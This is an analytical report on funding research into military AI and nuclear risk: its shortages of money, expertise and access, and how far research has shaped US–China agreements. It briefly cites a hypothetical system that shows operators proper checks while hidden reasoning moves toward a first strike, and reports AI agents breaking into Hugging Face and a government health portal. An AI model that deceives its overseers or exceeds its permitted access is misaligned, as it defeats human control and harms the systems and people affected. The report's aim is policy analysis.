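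A shortage of trained people would also limit how fast new money could be used. The guessed $1.6 million to $6.3 million a year in unfunded AI proposals would pay for 10 to 42 full-time researchers at $150,000 each. The whole field outside government has about 39, so at the upper end it would have to double within a year or two, and it is doubtful that enough qualified people are available. Many of the applicants probably already work in the field and must keep raising their own salaries, so funding them would keep them employed but add fewer researchers than these figures suggest.

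### What secrecy hides

If access were the main shortage, well-paid people with the right training would still be unable to answer important questions and would have to rely on analogies and substitutes. Much of the field's work fits this description. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list 26 military systems from public sources, none of them for nuclear early warning. They have to hedge even about well-known weapons, saying that Russia's Lancet drone "reportedly" picks targets with AI and that an Estonian ground robot "potentially" does. Fujimoto and Benz illustrate deception in nuclear command with an invented system that shows its operators all the proper checks while its hidden reasoning moves towards a first strike.

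Open sources show more about what armed forces plan to do than about the systems they will use. The Pentagon has published a strategy for a joint command network in which AI helps to organise and analyse data from all the services. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) into that network. Outsiders therefore know that the United States intends to connect its nuclear command to a network that uses AI, but not which models will handle which data or how those models performed in tests.

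Secrecy is not the only reason for such gaps. Some of the knowledge that researchers want may not exist, even in classified form. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal departments, has recommended that the Pentagon develop a framework for measuring progress on the version of this network that includes allies. This suggests that the Pentagon lacked a good measure of its own.

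| Question | What outsiders can study | What they cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| What are armed forces buying? | Budgets, purchase notices, strategies and audits | Performance, and anything bought in secret |
| How do language models behave in a crisis? | Commercial models, in tests that others can repeat | Models adapted with military data and instructions |
| Do people trust software too much? | Experiments with volunteers or willing officers | What operators do under real procedures |
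| How often does warning software raise false alarms? | Published history and simulations | Current error rates and recent near-misses |
| How would a rival respond? | Wargames, dialogues and published doctrine | War plans and leaders' private orders |

Secrecy probably hinders research on trust in software the least, because automation bias is a human tendency that researchers can study without a real weapon. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite two experiments in which people relied too much on a machine's advice about whether to kill. A duty officer with years of training may behave differently from a volunteer, but researchers can reduce that doubt by recruiting officers.

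Tests on commercial models are also cheap, and they can expose a weakness that a military version may share. A good result is much less informative. Even if a commercial model does not escalate in 1,000 simulated crises, an adapted version with different instructions could. Payne's results, for example, changed when he added a deadline.

Secrecy does the most damage to estimates of how likely an accident is. Suppose a warning network classifies 1,000 events a day. If it mistakes one event in 100,000 for an attack, it produces nearly four false alarms a year, and if it mistakes one in a million, about one every three years. At the higher rate, officers would probably learn to distrust the network. At the lower rate, officers on a short tour might never see it fail and could trust it too much. An outsider who knows exactly how the software works, but not its error rate or test conditions, cannot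 tell which danger is more realistic.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggest a partial way round this. An international forum could agree on how to test military AI, and each government would then run the tests with its own staff. Because the forum could write the tests without seeing sensitive details, outside experts could improve the testing of systems they never see. The public would still not learn the results, and a rival would have little reason to believe a government that said its own systems had passed.

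Rival states share even less with each other than they do with their own researchers. Fujimoto and Benz cite a warning by Chris Meserole, a specialist in AI policy, that an accident with military AI would be exceedingly hard to defuse if the other side mistook it for an attack. The government at fault would have to explain why its system failed and show that the failure would not happen again. With current models it may be unable to do either, even if it shared all its records. Access and expertise are both missing in that situation, and more of one would be of limited use without the other.

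### Which shortage limits which work

Money seems to be scarcest for research that needs only public material, such as experiments with commercial models, wargames with volunteers and studies of military purchasing. These projects are fairly cheap and need nobody's permission, and the consortium's figures show far more demand than funding. The main doubt is how good the AI proposals were. The donors could settle this by publishing the number of AI proposals and the scores reviewers gave them.

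Expertise looks scarcest in work that closely combines the two subjects, such as writing tests for a nuclear warning system or deciding which AI failures a safety rule must cover. The evidence for this is thinner, consisting of a funder's statement, a few partnerships and complaints from researchers who want a larger role, but the two fields differ enough to make the claim believable. Fujimoto and Benz advise AI researchers to study how arms control specialists think about agreements, stability, verification and deterrence before joining in, so each field lacks knowledge of the other. Money can reduce this shortage, but only after people have had time to learn.

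Access is the tightest limit on any study of how real systems perform. This is the best supported of the three diagnoses, because governments acknowledge keeping the relevant records secret. Access also limits dialogues between rivals. A donor can pay for travel and a venue, but officials in Beijing or Moscow decide whether anyone well informed attends. The consortium now asks every applicant about its relationships with, or access to, the people it wants to influence, which favours established institutes and former officials over newcomers.

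The case for giving to this field assumed that doubling its budget would achieve about as much as doubling a budget elsewhere. That assumption is most plausible for public research and least plausible for studies of secret systems. Doubling spending on private studies of warning software, without an agreement with the government that runs it, would mostly pay for more tests on substitutes for the software.

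## Whether the research changes what governments do

A study of military AI makes war less likely only if someone with power over weapons or policy acts on it. A donor who claims that a grant achieved this has to show that the money produced a proposal, that officials knew of it, that a government adopted it, and that the government would not have done the same thing anyway. Grant records usually document the proposal, but donors mostly have to guess what the government would have done without it.

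### Rules for drones that meet at sea

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "International Autonomous Incidents Agreement" in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). They worried that an autonomous ship or aircraft in a disputed area might keep following its programming when the situation changed, and that the other side would not be able to tell whether its actions were intended. They looked for rules that a state would harm itself by breaking. Under a "shoot-second" rule, for example, an armed drone fires only after it has been fired at, so no drone would start a fight if every state followed the rule. Such rules are also easier to check than limits on software, because a rival can watch how a drone behaves without reading its code.

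In 2023 Founders Pledge and a fund it advised each gave CNAS $100,000 to develop the idea. CNAS's draft covered encounters between American and Chinese drones at sea and in the air. CNAS considered what the two sides should tell each other about deployments, whether a drone should signal how autonomous it is, and whether to close some areas to drones. Founders Pledge found the draft much more concrete than most earlier writing because it worked through the clauses of existing agreements.

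CNAS then tested the draft at a workshop with current and former American officials, military officers, scholars and people from AI companies. Some had recently met Chinese experts in unofficial talks and said what they thought Beijing might accept. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution also ran an exercise set in 2030, in which China is holding live-fire drills around the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, the United States sends ships and aircraft to support the Philippines, and both sides deploy large numbers of autonomous systems. Several groups worked out how the crisis might develop, depending on which measures the two countries had agreed beforehand.

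The design is sensible because it compares the same crisis under different rules. But with only a few groups, a difference in outcome may reflect who was in each group rather than the rules. Christian Ruhl's account of the participants mentions nobody from the Chinese government or armed forces, so the exercise was a better test of how Americans would use the rules than of how China would.

The participant was probably wrong to think that this one day had taken more person-hours than all earlier work on the subject. UNIDIR had published a paper on confidence-building measures for military AI in May 2023, and Ruhl himself mentions a paper by the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and OpenAI.

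Thomas Shugart's final report for CNAS, published in March 2024, includes an appendix of draft clauses that negotiators could use. He recommends that the United States start with its own declaration, coordinated with its allies, then seek small changes to existing US–China agreements, and only later seek a fuller set of rules. Those rules would include radio frequencies on which crewed ships can reach drones, a promise not to blind a drone's navigation sensors, and a ban on putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft.

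The nuclear ban fits badly with the rest of Shugart's advice. He says that agreements work best when each side can check the other's compliance. In his view, a rival can check a drone's position, markings and broadcasts, but not whether it carries a nuclear weapon. The ban is also the only measure that neither side could suspend. It may still be worth having as a promise, but it would depend on trust that the two countries lack.

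No government appears to have adopted the agreement. Breaking Defense quotes Shugart as predicting "a tough slog" in which China might be of little help. In its 2026 review of its report on military AI, Founders Pledge claims some credit for other diplomatic results but does not mention this agreement, though a funder would have good reason to mention a success. However, the project looked 5 to 15 years ahead, so it is too early to call it a failure, and naval officers may have used parts of it in private.

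Even if drones come under new rules, the grant may not be the reason. In early 2024 the International Maritime Organization, the UN body for shipping, was already planning voluntary guidance on autonomous ships for 2025 and binding rules for 2028.

### Biden, Xi and human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to New Hampshire Public Radio (2024), China had never said this before. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026), who was Biden's national security adviser at the time of the meeting, calls it the two leaders' first substantive joint statement on the security risks of AI. The statement is not binding and, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, "did not amount to a formal agreement".

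Founders Pledge says it funded dialogues that "preceded" both the statement and a US law that followed within weeks. Its *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* lists a $100,000 grant for the most relevant one, the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. Brookings (2025) reports that the participants had found they agreed on keeping humans in control of nuclear launches, and presents the presidents' statement as endorsing that principle. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who has taken part in such talks, goes further in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), saying that the agreement was "only possible by years of quiet dialogue" at the unofficial level.

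All these witnesses organised, joined or paid for the talks, so they have a motive to believe that their work mattered. They may still be right, and participants know things that outsiders don't.

The fact that the talks came before the statement adds very little evidence that they made it possible. American and Chinese experts hold unofficial talks on so many subjects that some will have preceded almost any agreement between their governments. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the talks made the statement possible, and a 95 per cent chance that such talks would have taken place even if they made no difference. Learning that the talks took place should raise the 30 per cent only to about 31.

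The effect of the Founders Pledge grant is even harder to establish. Brookings (2026) says its dialogue with Tsinghua has run for seven years, so the talks began around 2019, three years before Ruhl's report, and the grant cannot have started them. It may have paid for meetings that would not otherwise have happened, or replaced money that Brookings could have found elsewhere.

The statement also has good explanations that don't involve the talks. The idea was already public, since Horowitz and Scharre had proposed strict human control of nuclear launches in 2021, and Shanahan had rejected automated nuclear retaliation in 2019, when he led the Pentagon's AI centre. American officials were also working on the wider subject themselves. In February 2023, the Pentagon overhauled its policy on autonomous systems and the State Department proposed international norms for military AI, according to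 Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023).

The statement also required little change from either country. According to The Edge Singapore, Sullivan told reporters that neither country had been about to give AI control of its nuclear weapons, and he called human control "a good place to start". Horowitz and Scharre had predicted that most states would sign such a promise only if it matched what they already did. The two governments would have needed little persuading if they gave up nothing by agreeing.

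But the fact that China gave up little by agreeing does not explain why it agreed in 2024 and not in 2021. Perhaps Chinese officials first had to be sure that the phrase hid no trap, and unofficial talks are a natural place to check. Dated notes showing that a wording appeared in the talks before it appeared in a government draft would support this, as would the testimony of a Chinese negotiator with no tie to the dialogue. It would also help to know which ideas the participants agreed on and the governments then ignored, because a list of successes alone cannot show how often such talks succeed.

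One other case comes closer to this standard. China cut off military talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. Sarah Beran, the top China official on Biden's National Security Council, told NPR that the US side used unofficial dialogues to suggest at what level and on what topics the talks might resume. Officials then negotiated the details through formal channels, and Biden and Xi agreed in 2023 to restart the talks. Beran was present when decisions were made, although she will soon lead an organisation that runs such dialogues. Her account suggests that having a dialogue available is useful, but it isn't evidence for the value of research, because the ideas came from the government and the outside experts passed them on.

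The case that dialogue with Chinese experts influenced the US law is weaker. Founders Pledge doesn't name the law but probably means the annual defence act of December 2024, which states that AI should not compromise the principle of human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. Congress spends most of a year writing this act, so it had probably drafted the clause before Biden and Xi met. Members of Congress could also hear the same view from US generals, so the dialogue is an unlikely source.

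### The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972

Supporters of confidence-building measures often cite the US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which the two governments negotiated from 1967 and signed in 1972. It restricted dangerous manoeuvres and harassment, specified signals for ships to use, and required regular consultations between the two sides.

CNAS reports that the agreement made collisions and near-collisions fewer and less severe, but Soviet warships still deliberately pushed against American ships in the 1980s. Shugart compares this with a case from March 2023, when a Russian fighter dumped fuel and flew in front of an American drone over the Black Sea, then hit it. According to CNAS (2024), this behaviour would have broken the agreement if the drone had carried a crew. Yet Shugart concludes that better rules probably would not have prevented the collision, because a state that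 wants to break a rule can do so.

Outside research played no visible part in the origins of the 1972 agreement. The CNAS reports trace Cold War measures of this kind to the Cuban missile crisis, which left both governments wanting to avoid a war that neither intended. Neither report mentions a think tank, university or private donor. The reports were not written to trace such influence, so a historian might still find a scholar whose ideas reached the negotiators, but the precedent does not support the claim that such agreements need outside research.

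Researchers did matter later, when they helped to record that the agreement had worked. Shugart draws on a 1985 article by Sean Lynn-Jones that called it "a quiet success for arms control". In February 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, used the agreement as an example to argue for US–China measures that would include military AI.

The precedent may not apply well to drones. In 1972 each navy had sailors on the ships that might collide, so each had a direct reason to want rules. Losing an uncrewed boat is expensive but kills no one. Shugart thinks states may even find drones useful in a crisis because they can attack one without the consequences of killing people, and that either side might then set the rules aside.

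Experience in Asia is mixed too. Dangerous encounters between American and Chinese ships and aircraft continued after the two countries' 2014 agreement. Agreements between India and China to limit weapons along their border did not prevent deadly fighting in 2020, but they may have reduced the number of deaths, because the soldiers fought with fists and clubs instead of guns.

### The AI incident channel of September 2026

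On 25 September 2026, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that China's foreign ministry confirmed both. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the announcement did not specify which incidents should trigger a call, what each side would tell the other or when the channel would open.

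Outsiders had proposed something similar. The incidents agreement that Horowitz and Scharre proposed in 2021 included a possible military hotline. In May 2026 a scholar at the Tsinghua centre that runs the talks with Brookings suggested ways for the two countries to communicate about AI incidents, according to the newsletter *China, US launch AI dialogue*. She warned that one side could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, told NPR that several unofficial meetings on AI in Shanghai and Beijing that summer had been "very substantive". Founders Pledge had also coordinated $300,000 for the Carnegie Endowment, partly for unofficial talks about extreme risks from the most advanced AI.

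There is no public evidence that any of this produced the channel. The officials who worked on the channel came from the economic side of government. InfoCom reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, focused on it in meetings with Chinese officials before the summit. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the AI discussions as part of trade talks. Some participants in unofficial dialogues told NPR that the Trump administration gave them less attention than earlier administrations had.

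Apart from any research, two incidents gave the governments a reason to act. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that in July nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal. These incidents cannot explain the whole agreement, because the two countries had already decided at a summit in May to hold new talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). But they may well explain why the September agreement included an emergency channel.

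Progress since then has been slow. Bessent said in November that the dialogue had begun and that the two countries were setting up the channel, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reports in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. On 19 November Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that they should coordinate more closely on AI safety, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). But neither government appears to have announced a first formal round of the AI dialogue by then, although the two countries' trade board had first met on 13 November, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports.

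It is also unclear how much the channel concerns military AI. The possible topics Bessent listed after the summit were AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that the channel ought to alert both leaders quickly to an incident affecting nuclear command, but neither government has said that it shares her view.

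### Do states need the research?

The evidence from the four cases is strongest on whether governments acted and weakest on whether they needed outsiders to do so. A sceptic could still say that states act on their interests and that researchers supply the words afterwards.

| What the evidence would have to show | CNAS incidents agreement | Biden–Xi statement | 1972 agreement | 2026 channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
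| Outsiders had the idea beforehand | Strong | Strong | None found | Strong |
| Officials knew of their work | Strong for the US, none for China | Moderate | None found | Weak |
| Governments acted | None found | Strong | Strong | Strong, but without details |
| They would not have acted otherwise | Does not arise | Weak | Does not arise | Very weak |
| The danger fell | Does not arise | None | Moderate | Too early to tell |

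The pattern fits the sceptic's view fairly well. The most detailed proposal, from CNAS, had no visible effect on China, which Shugart thinks treats military contacts as a reward for good American behaviour. The presidents' statement required neither side to give anything up, and the 2026 channel followed a frightening summer. Shugart himself writes that confidence-building measures are only as strong as the political will behind them. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that US-China relations now allow.

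The choice of cases also biases the evidence in the research's favour. Founders Pledge lists at least six dialogues that it funded or recommended to donors, on subjects from nuclear risk to biology. With that many under way, some would precede an agreement by chance, and the others don't get press releases.

Defenders of the research can reply that a shared interest seldom determines what an agreement contains. Both governments wanted an incident channel in September, but they did not set its rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Officials under time pressure are likely to use definitions that already exist, such as those in the Brookings–Tsinghua glossary. Shugart adds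 that whoever describes a problem first has an advantage, because later negotiators find it hard to replace that description.

Scott Kennedy, who takes part in unofficial economic talks with China, makes a modest version of this case. He told NPR that such talks can "buy time" and prepare the ground, but cannot replace political leadership. The organisers of the Brookings talks seem to see their role similarly. In Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, they write that Biden and Xi "opened a window", and they offer to support both governments.

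On this view, much of the benefit of a ready-made proposal is the time it saves. Suppose, using invented figures, that good draft rules bring the channel into use six months earlier and that an AI accident serious enough to need it happens once every ten years. There is then about a 5 per cent chance that such an accident happens during those six months, when there would otherwise have been no working channel. The draft rules could therefore be worth a great deal if the accident might start a war, but they are worth nothing if officials would have written equally good ones just as quickly.

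The sceptic seems right about when governments act, since research did not visibly create a new government interest in any of these cases. The defenders have a better argument about what governments write down once they decide to act, but little evidence for it so far. The channel offers an unusually good chance to test that argument, because the outside proposals are already public and the rules are not yet written. If the final text adopts a threshold or definition that first appeared in one of those proposals, that would be better evidence of influence than anything in the record of the 2024 statement.

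## Ways to close the gaps and what they cost

Donors can fund more projects, train people in both AI and nuclear strategy, or try to arrange access to officials and real systems. Costs range from under $8,000 to put one official through a short course to tens of millions of dollars for a new institute. Cost is a poor guide to how useful a remedy is, because some of the most useful ones need a government's consent, which donors cannot buy.

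### Open calls for proposals

In an open call, donors name the subjects they care about, invite applications and choose among them. This mainly addresses a shortage of money. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York, the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers opened its second call on 2 April 2026, offering small grants of $50,000 to $200,000 over up to two years and large grants of $200,000 to $1 million over up to three. If a full-time researcher costs $150,000 a year, the largest grant pays for about 2.2 researchers for three years.

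Proposals must fit at least one of three focus areas (escalation, verification, and institutions and talent). The description of the escalation area includes AI as something that could become entangled with nuclear weapons. Applicants also choose up to two activities from a list that includes Track II dialogues, wargames, training and technical tools, so the call could fund several of the other remedies.

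Carnegie Corporation of New York issued its own, narrower call in January 2025. It planned to make five to seven grants of up to $500,000, and only to organisations based in the United States. The consortium also accepts individuals and foreign applicants, though it strongly prefers people based at a non-profit. Its members don't have to agree, so one donor can back an AI project that the others would refuse.

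Some terms of the new call suit established institutes better than new ones. The consortium caps overheads (rent, accounting and other running costs) at 15 per cent of direct costs. On a $1 million grant, that leaves about $870,000 for the work and $130,000 for overheads. An institute whose real overheads are 40 per cent of its direct costs would need about $348,000 to cover them, so it would have to raise nearly $220,000 elsewhere, which a large think tank may manage but a new group probably can't.

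The consortium is also wary of paying to build general expertise. Carnegie says that capacity-building "without a defined risk-reduction pathway is unlikely to be competitive", and that doctoral theses rank below applied research. This is reasonable for donors who want results within three years, but it leaves most of the shortage of expertise for others to address. The process is also slow, with the earliest decisions likely about eight months after the call opens. If a team proposed in May to test the newest AI model, that model will probably be out of date when the money arrives.

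### A short course for nuclear specialists

The Institute for Security and Technology's AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator is a course meant to make nuclear specialists more competent in AI. Carnegie paid $400,000 for it. According to the institute's *IST Launches the Andrew Carnegie AI–Nuclear Policy Accelerator* (2026), participants attend a five-day bootcamp near San Francisco, join monthly online seminars and work in small groups on tools for policymakers. Most have worked for at least seven to ten years, and they keep their jobs during the course, which runs from March to December.

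According to Carnegie Corporation of New York, the grant lasts 24 months and covers 25 to 30 people a year. That is 50 to 60 people in total, at $6,700 to $8,000 each. If the second class has 26 members, as the first did, the cost is about $7,700 per fellow. Employers also contribute by paying fellows' salaries during the course. If a fellow who costs $150,000 a year spends 15 of her 230 working days on the course, her employer contributes about $9,800, more than Carnegie pays per fellow.

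A week of practical work can show a nuclear planner how uneven AI models' abilities are. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' February roundtable described the models as "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others. A planner who has watched a model fail on an easy question will probably remember this better than one who read it in a briefing. She can also learn what to ask a company that offers her office a product, and meet people who can check the answers.

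A fellow on the Institute for Security and Technology's five-day course cannot learn to design a test for a warning system, estimate how often it will make a rare error, or find out why a model gave a certain answer. Those skills take years to learn. The institute calls the course "not a research fellowship", although according to Carnegie's grant record, fellows will develop research projects with mentors. A donor should therefore expect the course to produce better-informed officials and very little new research.

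The Institute for Security and Technology's *Meet the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator Inaugural Cohort* (2026) lists 26 fellows, chosen from over 100 applicants. Twenty work for the US government, its armed forces, or the laboratories and research centres that serve them. Carnegie justified its grant for the programme by saying that nuclear experts in universities and civil society lacked technical fluency, yet only three fellows come from those groups. The selection makes sense if the aim is to improve decisions inside government, since some fellows brief senior generals and others build decision-support tools for the nuclear forces. It does little for public research, and little for rival states because the institute preferred candidates from the United States, its allies and partner countries.

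The course also addresses only half of the "translation problem" between the two fields that speakers described at the roundtable, according to the Federation of American Scientists. It teaches nuclear specialists about AI but doesn't teach AI engineers about nuclear operations, though the engineers who give the demonstrations may learn some from their students.

### Fellowships and university posts

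Doctoral places and permanent university posts would ease the shortage of expertise, but slowly. A student with four years could learn both to train a model and to read a war plan, and a professor could teach others for decades. Fellowships in the nuclear field are usually much shorter. Ploughshares, the foundation behind the 2021 survey of the field, welcomed eight fellows in August, according to its *Nuclear Futures Fellows* (2026). Their programme emphasises long-term thinking and cooperation across issues. The Carnegie Council, an ethics institute separate from the Carnegie that makes the grants, is looking for one part-time fellow for 12 months, according to the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Carnegie Council and HFG Launch Nuclear Ethics and Security Fellowship* (2026). The fellow will study the ethics of extended deterrence, a nuclear-armed state's promise to defend its allies.

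No doctoral programme on the strategic risks of military AI appears to publish a price. The nearest comparison is a fellowship from the American Nuclear Society, which pays each of two fellows $95,000 to work in Congress for a year. For $95,000, 12 people could go through the accelerator. If a doctoral place also costs $95,000 a year, including fees and computing, a four-year degree costs $380,000. If half of the graduates leave for AI companies or other subjects, the cost per specialist who stays is $760,000.

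The main weaknesses of training new researchers are that it takes years and that they may leave when a grant ends. A student who starts in 2027 finishes in about 2031, when the models she studied first will be long obsolete. Her training is worth funding only if she learns methods that also work on later models, such as how to test a system that rarely fails. A permanent post keeps people from leaving when a grant ends, but it needs much more money at the start. If a university spends 4 per cent of an endowment each year, a post that costs $150,000 a year requires an endowment of $3.75 million.

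### Small grants and shared simulations

Small grants to independent researchers can start quickly and reach people whom institutes overlook. For example, the applicant for the crisis project on Manifund requested $70,000: $48,000 for half of one person's pay, $12,000 for computing and access to AI models, and $10,000 for hired engineers. In return, the applicant promises at least four public articles and one longer document. The request was still open, and no donor had agreed to the price.

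A lone researcher gets less supervision than one in an institute, and usually has less access to officials. The applicant depends on income from elsewhere for half of the working week, so a refusal there could end this project too. Small grants also take up more of donors' time. If a proposal of any size takes two days to assess, giving out $7 million in grants of $70,000 takes 200 days of assessment, against 14 days for grants of $1 million. Donors can reduce this work by giving one organisation a lump sum to divide among individuals, but they then have to trust its judgement.

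Much of the computer work could use a shared platform, so that each group would not have to build its own simulated crisis. The nearest example with a known price is Search for Common Ground's platform, which received $450,000 in the consortium's first round. Sharing a platform saves money and makes results comparable, because several groups can change one rule and keep the rest the same. But a flaw in the platform could affect every study that used it. If it rewarded a model for gaining territory, as Payne's game did, all of those studies would tend to find aggression.

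The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes the same fault in AI testing more generally: a benchmark can measure something precisely without measuring what matters for policy. The federation favours wargames because escalation comes from people interacting under pressure, which testing a model alone cannot show. Wargames need human players, who cost more than computing. Thirty retired officers at an assumed $1,000 a day each would cost $60,000 for two days, five times what the Manifund applicant requested for computing. CNAS's exercise on drones was one part of a $200,000 project.

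### Talks, access agreements and a public institute

Track II dialogues are meant to address the lack of access between rival states. Known grants include $100,000 for the Brookings talks and $440,000 to Inter Mediate, but funding does not guarantee that well-informed people will attend. The Federation of American Scientists wants regular dialogues of this kind as part of a wider exchange between governments, AI developers, military operators and outside experts. The participants would also report incidents to each other and hold joint exercises in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. These reports and exercises would provide more facts to discuss, though governments would have to release them first.

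An access agreement sets out what an outside researcher may see and publish, and who reviews her work. The federation's *Converging Risks* praises an arrangement on nuclear safeguards in AI models between Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American warheads. The arrangement is a useful precedent for cooperation between a company and a nuclear agency, but it dealt with the company's own models and did not let independent researchers test military software. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that strict regulation and the sensitivity of nuclear information make such cooperation unusually complex.

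The Federation of American Scientists recommends testing military systems for false alarms, resistance to deliberate manipulation, changes in performance over time, and how well people and software work together. Since many of these systems will be classified or cut off from outside networks, it thinks the government may need new ways for developers, operators and testers to collaborate securely. A lawyer and two researchers with security clearances would cost about $450,000 a year, at $150,000 each. Hiring them would be easier than securing an agreement, because the ministry or company can still refuse to sign or withdraw later. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026, which the federation calls a lesson for everyone involved, shows how such a relationship can break down.

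A public institute with its own legal remit could keep specialists for decades and hold the security clearances that private researchers lack. *Converging Risks* proposes enlarging the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the office in the US Department of Commerce that evaluates AI models, and adding a federally funded research centre beside it. Military AI would be only part of their work. The federation does not settle where such capacity should sit, but its candidates include Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies.

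Open Philanthropy paid about $55 million to set up CSET, and the Office of Net Assessment had a budget of $20 million a year. A staff of 20 working only on this subject would cost about $3 million a year. Governments can abolish the institutions they create, as the United States did with the Office of Net Assessment in 2025. An institute inside a defence ministry would have the best access but the least freedom to publish, while one outside it might publish more freely but have less access.

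### Project grants or core funding

Almost all of these remedies fund researchers through project grants. Donors like such grants because they can compare proposals, see what the money produced and stop funding if the results are poor. But the time applicants spend competing for grants is a hidden cost to the field. If each of the 500 applications to the consortium's first call took 20 hours to prepare, they took 10,000 hours in total, or more than five years of one person's work. At $150,000 a year, that time is worth about $830,000, or 15 per cent of everything the consortium awarded. Nearly all of that work produced no grant, though applicants learn something by writing a proposal.

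Core funding, which is not tied to a specific project, lets an institute keep a specialist between projects and move her to a new subject at once, for instance after an accident with military AI. MacArthur's last core grants gave ten organisations an average of $1.28 million each. But an institute may use core funding for work the donor did not have in mind. If it receives $1 million for its work on emerging technology, it might reasonably spend the money on research into chip smuggling, and a donor who cared about early warning would have little reason to object.

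A donor could avoid both problems by paying for a named post. For $750,000, an institute could employ a researcher for five years to work on AI and nuclear warning and let her choose her own studies. The donor would know what subject it was funding, and the researcher would not have to apply for the next year's salary every autumn. The consortium's grants last at most three years, so another donor would have to pay for most such posts.

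### An extra $10 million a year, spent in two ways

The split below, including the numbers of grants and posts, is illustrative. It assumes that new donors add $10 million a year, more than four times the estimated $2.3 million that private donors give now. In one version, the new donors believe money is scarcest, in line with Founders Pledge's view that the risks of AI-enabled warfare are "under-studied and under-funded". In the other, they believe expertise is scarcest, as Carnegie suggested when it funded the accelerator.

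The unit costs come from the examples above. A project grant costs about $450,000 over two years, the average first-round award, and a short course costs the same as one year of the accelerator. The platform's $450,000 pays for building it in the first year and for updates and human players after that. A $100,000 contribution to a Track II dialogue may not cover all of its costs.

| Use of the money | Cost per unit per year | If money is scarcest | If expertise is scarcest |
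|---|---|---|---|
| Project grants | $225,000 | 30 for $6.75 million | 4 for $0.90 million |
| Independent researchers | $70,000 | 20 for $1.40 million | 10 for $0.70 million |
| Long-term posts | $150,000 | 6 for $0.90 million | 20 for $3.00 million |
| Doctoral places | $95,000 | None | 40 for $3.80 million |
| Short courses | $200,000 | None | 4 for $0.80 million |
| Shared simulation platform | $450,000 | 1 for $0.45 million | 1 for $0.45 million |
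| Contributions to Track II dialogues | $100,000 | 4 for $0.40 million | 1 for $0.10 million |
| Review of proposals and mentoring | Varies | $0.10 million | $0.25 million |
| Total | | $10 million | $10 million |

The money-first budget would fund research immediately. If the project grants were spent entirely on staff, they would pay for 45 full-time researchers. The 20 half-time independent researchers would add the equivalent of 10 more, and the long-term posts another six. That makes 61, compared with an estimated 39 in the whole field outside government, so many of the grants would have to go to people who already work in it. It would be useful for them to spend more time on the subject, but the field would not gain 61 new members.

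Good proposals might run out before the money does. By the earlier guess, the consortium left $1.6 million to $6.3 million a year in promising AI proposals unfunded, less than the $6.75 million for project grants. If the low figure is right, donors would soon be choosing among proposals that reviewers had already thought weak. So even a donor who thinks money is the main constraint has good reason to start with a few million dollars a year and give more only if good applications keep arriving.

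The expertise-first budget produces less research in its early years. Its project grants, independent researchers and long-term posts would together support about 31 full-time people, and some of the 20 posts would only draw staff from other institutes. If all 40 doctoral students started together and half stayed, the field would gain 20 specialists after four years, about half as many as it has now. The four short courses would train 104 people a year, roughly as many as applied to the accelerator's first class. To keep standards up, donors would have to recruit from new groups, such as AI engineers or Indian and Pakistani officials.

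Access remains the largest gap under either plan. Outsiders still could not measure the false-alarm rate of a warning system or get a serving Chinese officer to attend a meeting. The donors could move $450,000 to a team with security clearances, but the team could not start work until a government signed an agreement. Neither plan includes a public institute, because that requires a law and a public budget, which private donors can only argue for.

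### What the Federation of American Scientists asks for

*Converging Risks* is the final report of the Federation of American Scientists' project with the Future of Life Institute. The federation (2026) announced the end of the project in May. The project held six roundtables and six briefings for policymakers and key offices, and more than 300 people took part. The report's executive summary lists funders among the intended readers, but the recommendations address the US government, with no separate list for philanthropists. The closest thing to a request for money is a remark that the science of evaluating AI needs "much more sustained investment".

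Private donors could still pay for parts of the programme. The Federation of American Scientists wants tests built around specific dangers and methods for turning test scores into estimates of real risk. A university group could work on both using public models. For example, it could measure how often officers accept a false warning from a model, then work out how many false alarms would reach a commander in a year. The federation also wants better access to companies' models, a national system for reporting AI incidents, and channels for warning other governments. These three need official authority, so a donor could pay only to design them.

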